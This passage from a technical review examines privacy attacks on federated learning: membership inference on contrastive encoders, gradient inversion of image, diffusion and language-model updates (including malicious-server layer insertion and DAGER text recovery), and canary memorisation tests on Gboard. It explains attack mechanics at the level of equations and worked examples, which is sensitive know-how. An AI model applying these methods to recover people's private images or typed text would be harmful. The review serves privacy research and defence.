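In the other version, the attacker uploads the altered model during training and measures the loss on the averaged model it gets back. Chen and colleagues support this version with loss curves but give no accuracy, so the 80% figure doesn't show that a client gains anything by interfering with other clients' training. The static version was less accurate than the similarity attack, though the two results may come from different stages of training.

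The training-time attack's decision rule is also unclear. According to the explanation, averaging should reduce the loss more for a member than for a non-member, but the pseudocode labels a record a member when the change is small. That rule could still work, because the attacker's first step raises the loss more for non-members, so their loss has further to fall when the server averages the altered model with honest ones. If so, the signal comes from the attacker's own step and not from the other clients. The other clients can't react to the tampering until the following round at the earliest, because they start the round described in the pseudocode from the previous global model.

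### Overfitting by design

The high scores come from models that Chen and colleagues deliberately overfitted. To speed up overfitting, they pretrained the initial global model for 500 rounds, but they do not say on which images. If a local training round is one pass over a client's data, a client that joins every time makes 1,000 passes in 100 rounds of federated training. Most of the attacks were still only about 60% accurate at that point. It isn't clear whether the 100 rounds include the pretraining. If they don't, the attacked model had trained for even longer, which makes the result more reassuring for an ordinary federation.

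The study also omits the number of clients and the degree of non-IID skew. Both should affect the attack, because each client's influence on the average shrinks as more clients join, and skewed data can make each client's model overfit more. Chen and colleagues conclude that highly skewed data increase the risk, but they ran no experiments on IID data for comparison.

The false-positive rate of about 10% in Chen and colleagues' results is another limitation, and they report no true-positive rate at a lower false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues used the precision and recall in several older papers on membership inference to calculate false-positive rates of 3% to 40%, which they consider too high to be practically meaningful.

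Some of the printed numbers are clearly wrong. Two of the linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 are listed with a recall of 0.100 and accuracies of 0.912 and 0.902. On a balanced test, an attack that finds only a tenth of the members can't be more than 55% accurate. A recall close to 1 would fit the reported accuracy and precision, so 0.100 is probably a misprint for 1.00. The text also puts CIFAR's training set at 5,000 images, while the table has the correct 50,000. These errors do not affect the similarity attack, whose three metrics are roughly consistent.

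The experiments show that a badly overfitted federated encoder exposes its training images to any client, but not how much a normally trained one exposes. Chen and colleagues also did not train a supervised model on the same clients and images, so the experiments don't show whether labels would have increased or reduced the exposure.

### The supervised benchmark

The closest supervised comparison is the work of Nasr and colleagues, who attacked federated classifiers both as a client and as the server. For each of several saved models, their attacker computes the loss on the target record, the gradient of that loss, and the outputs of each layer. It then feeds all of these to a neural network that predicts membership. Training pushes the gradient on each training record towards zero, so a small gradient suggests that the record is a member.

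Four participants trained two image classifiers (AlexNet and DenseNet) on CIFAR-100 and simpler networks on shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital discharge records (Texas100). The table shows each attack's accuracy. In the attack in the last column, the server raises the loss on the target records and isolates the victim by withholding the other participants' updates from it.

| Target model | Passive client | Active client | Passive server | Active server |
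|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Purchase100 | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.7% |

The passive server beat the passive client on every model because it receives each participant's update separately. The client gained another three to five percentage points by interfering with training. Nasr and colleagues tested the active attacks on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so chance could easily move a score by three points, but the gain appears for all four models, which makes it more believable.

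With AlexNet, the passive client's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. With four participants, it was 76.7% in this series but 73.1% in the main results, for what appears to be the same experiment, so differences of a few points between these results mean little.

On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues' similarity attack was 93.2% accurate, while Nasr and colleagues' passive client was 73.1% accurate at best. These figures don't show that contrastive training carries the greater privacy risk, because the experiments differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues pretrained their model in order to overfit it. Nasr and colleagues' supervised AlexNet also overfitted when trained centrally, classifying 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. The numbers of clients may differ, and so do the splits of the data. Nasr and colleagues assigned records to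 participants at random, and their CIFAR-100 participants had overlapping datasets because there were too few images to keep them separate. The attacks also use different information. Chen and colleagues' attack relies on the similarity of views, while Nasr and colleagues' uses gradients computed with the true label.

A fair test would train a contrastive and a supervised model with the same network architecture, clients and images, have the same attacker use its best method against each, and count the members it identifies at a very low false-positive rate. He and Zhang came closer to this in their centralized experiments than either federated study did, but they attacked only the classifier on top of the encoder.

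### What a series of global models adds

A client receives a new global model in every round it joins, while an outsider usually gets only the final one. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) therefore separates attacks that use model updates from those that use trends over training.

A trend can help because it gives each image the baseline that EncoderMI lacks. Suppose the similarity between views of a photograph of a plain object is 0.90 at round 100 and 0.91 at round 500, while for a cluttered photograph it rises from 0.70 to 0.88. A client with only the final encoder and a threshold of 0.90 would classify the plain photograph as a member and the cluttered one as a non-member. A client that had kept the earlier model would see the large rise for the cluttered photograph, which suggests memorisation. The baseline is imperfect because the earlier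 model may already have been trained on the image, but the client needs only extra storage to keep it.

Chen and colleagues' passive attacks don't use this advantage, because they examine each saved model separately. Nasr and colleagues do combine several models in their attacks, and they call repeated updates on the same data a key factor in the attacks' accuracy. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The server's attack was 57.4% accurate with AlexNet models from epochs 5 to 25 and 85.1% accurate with models from epochs 100 to 300, but it used five models each time. The increase therefore shows that later models reveal more, but doesn't show whether five models reveal more than one.

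A client with five global models had no clear overall advantage over someone attacking a single, centrally trained model. With AlexNet, the attack on the centrally trained model was 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the client. For Purchase100, the figures were 73.4% and 65.8%. Having five models may still have helped the client, because averaging hides part of each participant's contribution and makes the attack harder.

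### Stronger attacks since then

Recent attacks make better use of the training history, but most assume that the attacker is the server and the data is labelled. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the server use the other clients as a comparison group. For a given record, the server measures how closely each client's update matches the gradient that the record would produce. If clients' datasets don't overlap, at most one client has the record, so nearly all the updates were computed without it. The server then checks whether the target client's update stands out from the rest and averages the result over all rounds. Comparing clients in this way removes the need for the shadow models that many earlier attacks required.

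Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, ran this attack and several others on supervised models and reported the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Ten clients trained on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds, with one pass over their data per round, much less training than Chen and colleagues used. FedMIA still identified 12.4% of the target client's images. SeqMIA, which uses a recurrent network to track a record's loss and the model's confidence over time, identified 10.6%. A much simpler attack that tracks only the average loss identified 10.5%, although its AUC was just 0.65. Another attack, based on how steeply the loss changes, had an AUC of 0.80 but identified only 2.2%.

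Both FedMIA and SeqMIA, as Bai and colleagues ran them, need the clients' individual models, which an ordinary client never receives. In an additional test closer to what a client does receive, they attacked the average of a group of clients' models. FedMIA's true-positive rate fell to 1.5% and SeqMIA's to zero, but the simple loss attack's was still 13.3%. That is worrying for contrastive training too, because a client with the projection head can compute a contrastive loss for any image in every round. This loss would be noisier than a classifier's, since it depends on the random views and the negatives in the queue, but the client could average over many views.

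Bai and colleagues also compare IID with non-IID data, which Chen and colleagues do not. As the clients' data became more skewed, FedMIA's true-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 76.0%. Part of this increase may not reflect memorisation of individual images. Nine in ten of the non-members came from other clients, so with skewed data an attack can do well just by recognising which kinds of image the target client has. The result is also for an attack by the server, and a client attacking the global model would probably see a smaller effect.

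Their defence, CoFedMID, reduced the average true-positive rate of the seven attacks from 6.6% to 1.6% when two clients used it together, and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. It works mainly by having each client train on only some of the classes in each round. Clients with unlabelled images can't do this directly, although they could skip random subsets of their images instead.

In *Who Owns This Sample* (2025), a client in a federated graph network tries to identify both whether a record was used in training and which participant it belongs to. *GCL-Leak* (Wang and Wang, 2024) attacks federated contrastive learning on graphs and infers whether a particular link, such as a friendship, was in the training graph. The attacker has access to the embeddings of all the augmented views, which a client would not receive under federated averaging because they never leave the device.

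Apparently nobody has repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on federated image encoders, and in 2025 Sun and colleagues still described EncoderMI as the only membership inference attack designed for contrastive models. A useful replication would probably test whether an attacker can identify participating people as well as single images. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tests this for people, using centrally trained encoders of heart recordings. The attacker scores many short windows of one person's recording, summarises the scores and decides whether that person took part. The study reports the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. In a federation of hospitals, a patient often has many scans, so an attacker could combine weak evidence from each scan to reach a confident answer about the patient.

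## Reconstructing images from client updates

A curious server can try to reconstruct a client's training images from the client's update, an attack known as gradient inversion. A successful attack reveals more than a test of whether a particular image was in the training data. Similar attacks recover text.

Most research on gradient inversion concerns classifiers trained with labels. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of gradient inversion on updates from a contrastive model or a masked autoencoder. The closest evidence comes from federated diffusion models, which generate images and also train without labels. For contrastive models, some of the remaining questions can be answered by analyzing the loss mathematically.

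### Matching a classifier's gradient

In the easiest case, the client computes the gradient on one labelled image and sends that gradient to the server. The server has the same model, so it can compute the gradient that any other image would produce. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels to bring that image's gradient closer to the client's. After thousands of adjustments, the result may resemble the client's image.

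Early attacks minimised the squared distance between the two gradients. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, compared their directions instead. If $g^*$ is the client's gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient for a candidate image *x*, their attack solves

$$\min_x \; 1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g^*\|} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth images over noisy ones. This attack reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 14.0 dB on CIFAR-10 images with a trained ResNet, a standard image network, compared with 6.9 dB for the older attack. The older attack was far better on a small untrained network, at 46.3 dB against 18.0 dB, so its early success was weak evidence that it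 would work on realistic models.

The attack also needs the image's label, which the server can usually infer from the last layer's gradients. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for horse, and the correct label is cat. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each class's bias is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. The three gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only negative one identifies the label. A batch's gradient averages these values over its images, but the most negative entries still tend to belong to classes that are present. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer's weight gradients in a similar way.

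### Why a linear layer gives away its input

Gradient matching is a search and can fail. For a linear layer with a bias, the server may not need to search at all. Take one neuron that computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input *x*. Let δ be its error signal, meaning the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to *z*. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

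Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input *x*. For example, if the input is (2, 5) and the error signal is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, so the server recovers (2, 5).

The loss affects only the error signal δ, which cancels, so the same division works for any loss, including classification and contrastive losses. Geiping and colleagues proved that the division recovers the input of a network made of such layers, as long as each layer has at least one non-zero error signal.

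The division recovers the input exactly only when the batch contains a single input. Suppose the batch also contains the input (4, 1), with an error signal of 0.1. The summed weight gradient is then (1.0, 1.6) and the summed bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2.5, 4), a weighted average of the two inputs.

Most image networks begin with convolutions, so dividing a later linear layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that layer's input, not the pixels. In a contrastive model, the first linear layer is often the start of the projection head, and its input is the embedding. A server that receives the head's gradient for a single view could compute that view's embedding exactly and use it to infer attributes, as He and Zhang did with race. This fails if the head applies batch normalisation straight after the layer, because the normalisation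 cancels the bias and makes its gradient zero.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, do start with a linear layer. But they apply the same weights to every patch, so the division gives a mixture of the patches.

### What changes in a contrastive update

The gradient of a contrastive model is a sum with one term for each view. Each term is computed by backpropagating the error signal at that view's output. In SimCLR, unlike in most classifiers, that error signal depends on the other images in the batch, so a server has to reconstruct the whole batch together.

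This has an odd consequence for a batch of one image. With no other images there are no negatives, so the sum in the denominator of the loss contains only the positive:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}} = -\log 1 = 0$$

When a SimCLR batch contains only one image, the loss is zero whatever the image and the weights. The gradient is therefore also zero, and the update contains no information about the image. For a classifier, by contrast, a single image is the easiest case to attack. With an untrained network and five passes over the data, Geiping and colleagues reached 25.1 dB for a single image and 16.6 dB for a batch of eight. The smallest SimCLR batch that gives a nonzero gradient has two images, so the server has to recover four views together.

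MoCo doesn't have this protection. Its queue supplies negatives even for a single image, so the loss and gradient are not zero. The server usually doesn't know the queue, but it may not need to. Let *q* be the output for the view that passes through the trained encoder, $k_+$ the output for the other view, and $k_1, \dots, k_K$ the stored negatives. The error signal at *q* is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(p_+ k_+ + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i k_i - k_+\Big)$$

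where each *p* is that embedding's share of the sum in the loss. MoCo passes no gradient through the second encoder, so the other view and the entire queue influence the update only through this one vector. In the original MoCo it has 128 numbers, while even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The server could treat the vector as one more unknown and search for it along with the pixels. Inverting a MoCo update from one image should therefore be somewhat harder than inverting a classifier's update, but not hopeless.

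BYOL and masked autoencoders can also produce a non-zero gradient from one image, because their losses don't compare it with other images. However, batch normalisation can make the images in a batch affect each other.

Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the server can't recover a patient's diagnosis label from a client's update. The lack of labels also makes images harder to reconstruct. In a classifier's update, labels were easy to recover and made the search for the image easier. A contrastive update depends on a second view of the image instead of a label, and the server has no comparably easy way to recover that view.

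Even a perfect reconstruction would give the server the view that the client trained on, not the original file. A SimCLR view may show only a small part of a photograph, in distorted colours, so a face outside the crop can stay hidden. But the client makes new views of the same photograph over many rounds, and a server that recovered several could piece more of it together. Supervised training often alters images too, though usually more mildly.

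Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a critical review of gradient inversion, that some of the best-known results come from a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v2. Although these attacks start from self-supervised weights, they do not test self-supervised learning, because the gradient they invert comes from a classification loss with labels.

### Inverting a federated diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For each training image $x_0$, the client picks a random time step *t*, often between 1 and 1,000, and a random noise image ε. It then mixes the two, with more noise at later steps, and trains the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is

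$$L = \big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,\; t\big) \big\|^2$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as *t* increases. The target is noise that the client itself generated, so the training needs no labels. As with a contrastive update, the server doesn't know the random choices behind the gradient.

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GIDM*, designed an attack in which a curious server searches for the image, the noise and the time step together. The attack adjusts its guesses to minimise the distance between the gradient they would produce and the one the client sent. It adjusts only the image and the step for 50 iterations, then all three for the next 50. Because the step is a whole number, the attack keeps a score for every possible step and uses the one with the highest score. Ordinary differentiation can't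 handle that choice, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they pass gradients through it.

The attack has two phases. In the "generative" phase, the server uses the diffusion model, which it has at the end of training, to restrict the search to plausible images. It adjusts the model's random input until the output produces roughly the right gradient. For a face, the result has about the right colours and outline but the wrong hair or background. In the fine-tuning phase, the server adjusts the pixels directly. In one example, the generative phase took 5,000 iterations and the fine-tuning phase took 1,500.

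*Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, contains the most detailed results. The table shows structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Huang and colleagues adapted the first two attacks from classifiers to diffusion models. One of them, Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019), is the original gradient-matching attack.

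| Attack | Faces, 128×128, noise and step known | Bedrooms, 128×128, noise and step known | CIFAR images, 32×32, both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| *Inverting Gradients* | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Generative phase only | 0.71 | 0.54 | not reported |
| Full attack | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

When the server knows the noise and the step, for instance because it chose them, the attack recovers the images almost perfectly. The paper gives PSNRs of 79 dB for faces and 90 dB for bedrooms, but these are not comparable with the other PSNRs here because they assume a maximum pixel value of 255, while the errors appear to be for pixels between 0 and 1. With a maximum of 1, the PSNRs would be about 31 and 41 dB.

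The attack's performance is less certain when the client keeps the noise and step private, which is the more realistic case. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported only moderate similarity on tiny images and wrote that larger ones remained difficult. The 2025 version shows nearly identical reconstructions at 128×128 with both unknown, but it doesn't explain what improved. It is also inconsistent about whether the rival attacks received the true noise and step or random ones. Huang's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, includes the same study, but its conclusion claims success only for a server that knows both. The result for private noise therefore needs replication, although the one for known noise is solid.

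In an experiment on one face, not knowing the time step seemed to hurt reconstruction more than not knowing the noise. When Huang and colleagues left the time step at a random value, the result was close to random pixels. When they left the noise at a random value instead, the result was still clearly a face, though without the right details. They compare the time step to a class label, because both strongly affect the gradient. A server could in principle try all 1,000 steps, but each would need a separate search.

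Other conditions also favoured the attack. It targeted one client, which sent an exact gradient in each round rather than the result of many local steps. The researchers tested no defences, and the attack needs the client's individual gradient, which secure aggregation would hide. The diffusion model had also trained on the images under attack, so it may have helped partly because it had memorised them.

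A contrastive federation would be harder to attack than a diffusion one in at least two respects. Contrastive training uses the images in a batch as each other's negatives, while diffusion training gives each image its own loss. Diffusion training also gives the server a model that can generate images, which a contrastive encoder can't do. An attacker could use a generator from elsewhere, but Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that searching only over the input to a fixed generator produces images similar in content to the originals, not accurate copies.

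### Many local steps and large batches

In ordinary federated averaging, the server receives only the total of a client's local steps, each of which starts from slightly different weights. Du and colleagues measured how much this weakens an attack on a classifier. They used LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features. A lower LPIPS means the images are more similar.

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
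|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four images | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-100, eight images | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |

They consider an image unrecognisable if it scores above 0.1, so by their measure the attack fails after two to four steps. That cutoff may be too strict, since the faces from Huang and colleagues' generative phase scored 0.11 and still resembled the originals, but reconstruction clearly gets worse with more steps. Knowing the client's batch size and other training settings made almost no difference to the attack once the client used several batches.

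Geiping and colleagues found that even 100 local steps did little to protect an image. Their client started with an untrained network and trained it on a single image at a very low learning rate, so the weights barely moved and every step had nearly the same gradient. A client with thousands of images trains on different images at different steps, which makes its update much harder to invert.

Both recent reviews also found that larger batches, higher resolution and further training make inversion harder. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well only below a resolution of 64×64 and with fewer than 30 images. Guo and colleagues found that the network also matters, since the attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on 64 images with the smaller ResNet-18. They also derived a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size, but the proof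 assumes a much simpler optimisation problem than that of a real network.

Fan and colleagues dispute that realistic training protects clients. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only selected parts of the gradient and changes the search to avoid overshooting. On CIFAR-10 it reached 23.1 dB for batches of 16 and 19.8 dB for batches of 64, while Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 10.3 and 9.4 dB. Fan and colleagues consider most images recognisable above 15 dB. These results are for one local step and a small ten-layer ResNet. When clients took 12 steps on medical images of tissue, Fan and colleagues rated the risk as "medium", meaning that the attack could recover only a small portion of the images recognisably. The two sides disagree about large batches, but both find that several local steps make the attack much weaker.

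Newer attacks try to account for those steps. *NL-SME* (2025) approximates the client's path with two sets of weights placed symmetrically around a central point. It averages the gradients at both sets and matches the result to the update. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists large batches and leakage over several rounds among the settings that attacks now cover.

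Other work studies clients that train only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a large pretrained model. Guo and colleagues could recover low-resolution images from such updates but not high-resolution ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers with adapters and uses an image generator to narrow the search, but it again relies on a label that the server infers.

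These findings suggest that contrastive training tends to be harder to attack. SimCLR works best with large batches, and each image adds two views for the server to recover. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch gives the same gradient. The argument relies on counting, so it should not depend on the labels. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and a 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so the limit is about 166 images for a classifier and 83 for a two-view method. Above that limit, the gradient alone can't determine the batch, though knowledge of what photographs look like may still help the server choose between the candidates. For 32×32 images, the limit is about 8,000 views, so it offers little protection.

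A client also loses some of this protection if it trains other models on the same images. Huang studied this case with servers that collude. With handwritten digits and a small network, one server's attack began to fail at a batch of eight, but two servers together recovered images fairly similar to the originals from a batch of 64. If a hospital pretrains an encoder in one federation and trains a classifier on the same scans in another, the classifier's updates could expose scans that the encoder's updates alone would not have exposed.

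### A server that alters the model

A malicious server that can insert its own layer into the model doesn't have to search for the images. The best-known attack of this kind is Robbing the Fed, by Fowl and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe and test. The server adds a linear layer at the front of the network, in which every neuron measures the same property of the input, such as its brightness. Each neuron has a different cutoff and responds only to images above it.

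Suppose two neighbouring neurons have cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.5, and a batch contains images with brightness 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8. The first neuron responds to all three images and the second only to the last two. If the rest of the network treats the two neurons alike, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of the darkest image. The server then uses the same division as before:

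$$x = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i - \partial L/\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial L/\partial b_i - \partial L/\partial b_{i+1}}$$

With enough neurons, most images fall between cutoffs of their own, and batch size hardly matters.

Like the simple division, the attack works with any loss that produces a non-zero error signal. In SimCLR, the other images in the batch affect the size of that signal, but that signal cancels out, so the dependence between images no longer protects them. The server would recover views and would need enough neurons to separate two per image. A SimCLR batch of one image would still reveal nothing, because every error signal is zero. With a masked autoencoder, a layer that the server places before the masking step receives the whole image, while a layer placed after it receives only the visible patches.

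Some other malicious attacks do need labels. In one called Fishing, the server lowers the model's confidence in a chosen class, which makes images of that class dominate the update. Geiping and colleagues showed that a server can also strengthen an image's gradient by swapping two classes in the final layer. Neither method works directly on a contrastive model, which has no class outputs, but a malicious server doesn't need them if clients accept changes to the architecture. It may also be able to get around secure aggregation. In LOKI, a related attack, the server sends each client different convolution filters so that it can separate the clients' contributions even after they have been added together.

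Both reviews regard such attacks as impractical because clients can easily detect the altered model. This assumes that clients check the models they receive. A hospital with its own engineers can compare each incoming model with an agreed architecture, and Guo and colleagues recommend that clients do so. A phone user can't realistically do this, and the company that runs the server often also writes the software on the phone. In that case, protection has to come from an outside check of the software or from noise that the phone adds before it sends anything.

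## Phone keyboards and federated next-word prediction

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, uses federated learning to train its language models on what people type. Google first tried this in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). The training is self-supervised. The model learns to predict the next word in what users type, so the training target is private text.

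### What the phones train and send

The models are tiny by current standards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The model has 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 to 30,000 words, each represented by 96 numbers. Google trains separate models for each language and country. Some suggest the next word or a longer completion, and others re-rank the candidates for a word while the user is still typing it.

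A phone takes part only under certain conditions, such as when charging and on an unmetered connection. It trains the model on the text stored on the phone and uploads only the change in the weights. The server waits for at least 6,500 phones in each round. Xu and colleagues list models that trained for 430 to 3,600 rounds, and they estimate that 0.8 million phones were available for the smallest population (Portuguese in Portugal) and 16.6 million for the largest (Portuguese in Brazil).

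### Testing memorisation with planted phrases

Anyone with the app can examine the finished model, so Google needs to know whether it has memorised what individuals typed. The usual test adds a "canary", a random phrase that the model could not predict from ordinary language, to the training data. After training, testers check whether the model assigns the canary a higher probability than other random phrases. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method.

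Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, tested for unintended memorization in a simulated federation of 392,000 users, built from posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. They planted 90 canaries, each made of five random words, such as "dns scoring investigate compact auto". They gave each canary to between 4 and 103 users, replacing about 1%, 10% or all of those users' sentences with it.

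They then tested each canary in two ways. The first test gives the model the canary's first word *p* and measures how surprising it finds the remaining words $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$P(s \mid p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \Pr(s_i \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A canary counts as memorised if this number is lower than for any of two million random sequences of the same length. An attacker could use this test to confirm a guess. In the second test, a search program starts from only the first word and looks for the most likely continuation. If it finds the canary, an attacker could extract the phrase without knowing it beforehand.

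| Training method | Memorised, first test (of 90) | Extracted, second test (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Central, shuffled data | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Federated averaging, shuffled data | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Central, data grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging, data grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 |
| The same, with clipped updates | 11 | 0 |
| The same, with clipping and noise | 12 | 0 |

Federated averaging greatly reduced memorisation when the data was grouped by user. On shuffled data, where each simulated user held a random mix of everyone's sentences, it increased memorisation. With grouped data, a canary that belongs to a few users enters training only in the rounds they join, and the server averages their updates with hundreds or thousands of others. Shuffling spreads the copies over many users, so the model trains on the canary far more regularly.

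Limiting the size of each user's update ("clipping") more than halved the number of memorised canaries, and adding noise brought no further improvement (last two rows). The noise still matters because clipping alone gives no formal guarantee against untried attacks, but the guarantee with noise was weak here (ε = 18.8).

In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on real phones. They trained a Spanish model for Gboard with clipping and noise, using 20,000 devices per round for 2,000 rounds. They also included 189 artificial devices carrying 27 canaries. The table shows where each group of three canaries ranked among two million random phrases. A rank of 1 means that the model gave the canary a higher probability than any of the random phrases.

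| Devices sharing the canary | 1 copy per device | 14 copies per device | 200 copies per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637,000 to 1.6 million | 1,600 to 542,000 | 270,000 to 894,000 |
| 4 | 281,000 to 1.37 million | 1 to 762 | 263 to 4,900 |
| 16 | 3,700 to 129,000 | all 1 | all 1 |

Given a canary's first two words, the search program listed the correct ending among its top five for one canary held by four devices and for all six canaries that sixteen devices repeated 14 or 200 times. It found none of the canaries held by only one device. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe those canaries as far from memorised, which is fair, though the rank of 1,600 suggests that the model retained a trace of one. If it had retained nothing, the chance of any of the nine single-device canaries ranking that high would be under 1%.

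The test conditions were harsher than normal use. Each artificial device joined about 1,150 rounds, while Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate that a real phone would join about ten if the population were four million. Protection is weakest for text that several people share, such as an office door code, because a privacy guarantee for one user deteriorates quickly when applied to a group. A guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁸ for one person becomes ε = 16 with δ = 0.53 for sixteen people, which is almost no protection.

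Canary counts also depend on how the test is set up. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found, in fine-tuned language models, that a few copies of a canary planted late in training can leave a stronger trace than many copies planted early. Planting more canaries can greatly increase how much of each one the model memorises, so a test with 90 canaries may overstate the risk to a single unusual phrase. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) prompts a model with the start of a real training passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). This test is closer to a real leak, but it suits large models better than a keyboard model that struggles with contexts longer than a few words.

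### Recovering text from an update

A server that sees a phone's update before averaging can learn much more than a user of the finished model can. It can infer a classifier's labels from the last layer's gradients, and in next-word prediction those labels are the words typed on the phone.

In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model through its output layer. They recovered typed words with high accuracy and could also reconstruct their order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

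If the model uses separate tables of word vectors for input and output, the input layer can leak the same words through its non-zero gradients, which is the risk Bonawitz and colleagues described. Xu and colleagues chose separate tables for Gboard because shared ones made it hard to fine-tune a pretrained model.

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced FILM, an attack that turns such a list of words into sentences by using a language model to search for fluent orderings. It can reconstruct one sentence well from a batch of up to 128, or several if the attacker repeats the attack. Keeping the word vectors fixed during fine-tuning blocked the attack with little harm to the model.

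Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, recovered whole batches without the gradient of the word vectors. Their attack targets transformers, the architecture of current large language models. Let *Z* be the matrix of input embeddings for the batch's *b* tokens, each with *d* numbers, and let *Q* be the result of multiplying *Z* by a weight matrix $W^Q$ in the first attention layer. Then

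$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. For example, if *d* is 3 and the batch has two tokens, the columns all lie in one plane through the two tokens' embeddings. Any other word's embedding would almost certainly lie off that plane. The server can therefore test every word in the vocabulary at every position and keep those whose embeddings lie in the space the columns span.

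To put the words in order, DAGER starts with a possible first word and appends each candidate for the second. It runs each pair through the first block of the model and checks whether the result fits the gradient of the second attention layer in the same way. It keeps the pairs that pass, tries a third word, and continues to the end of the sentence. This works because GPT-style models compute the output at each position only from the words up to that point.

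The table shows the word overlap between the recovered and original film reviews (ROUGE-1, where 100 is perfect). TAG and LAMP are earlier attacks that search for text whose gradient matches the observed one, much as image inversion does with images.

| Attack and model | 1 sentence | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG, GPT-2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 31.4 | 6.8 | – | – | – |
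| DAGER, GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| DAGER, LLaMA-2 7B | – | – | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

DAGER fails once the batch has about as many tokens as an embedding has dimensions, because the gradient's columns then span the whole embedding space and the attack can't rule out any word. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions and LLaMA-2's have 4,096, so the attack can recover larger batches from LLaMA-2. It is weaker against BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions, so the attacker can't check the sentence one word at a time. With eight reviews, the overlap for BERT was 37.1.

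Taking several local steps protects text much less than it protects images. DAGER still scored 95.4 on 16 reviews after 40 local steps (ten passes in batches of four). A higher learning rate reduced the score to 84.2.

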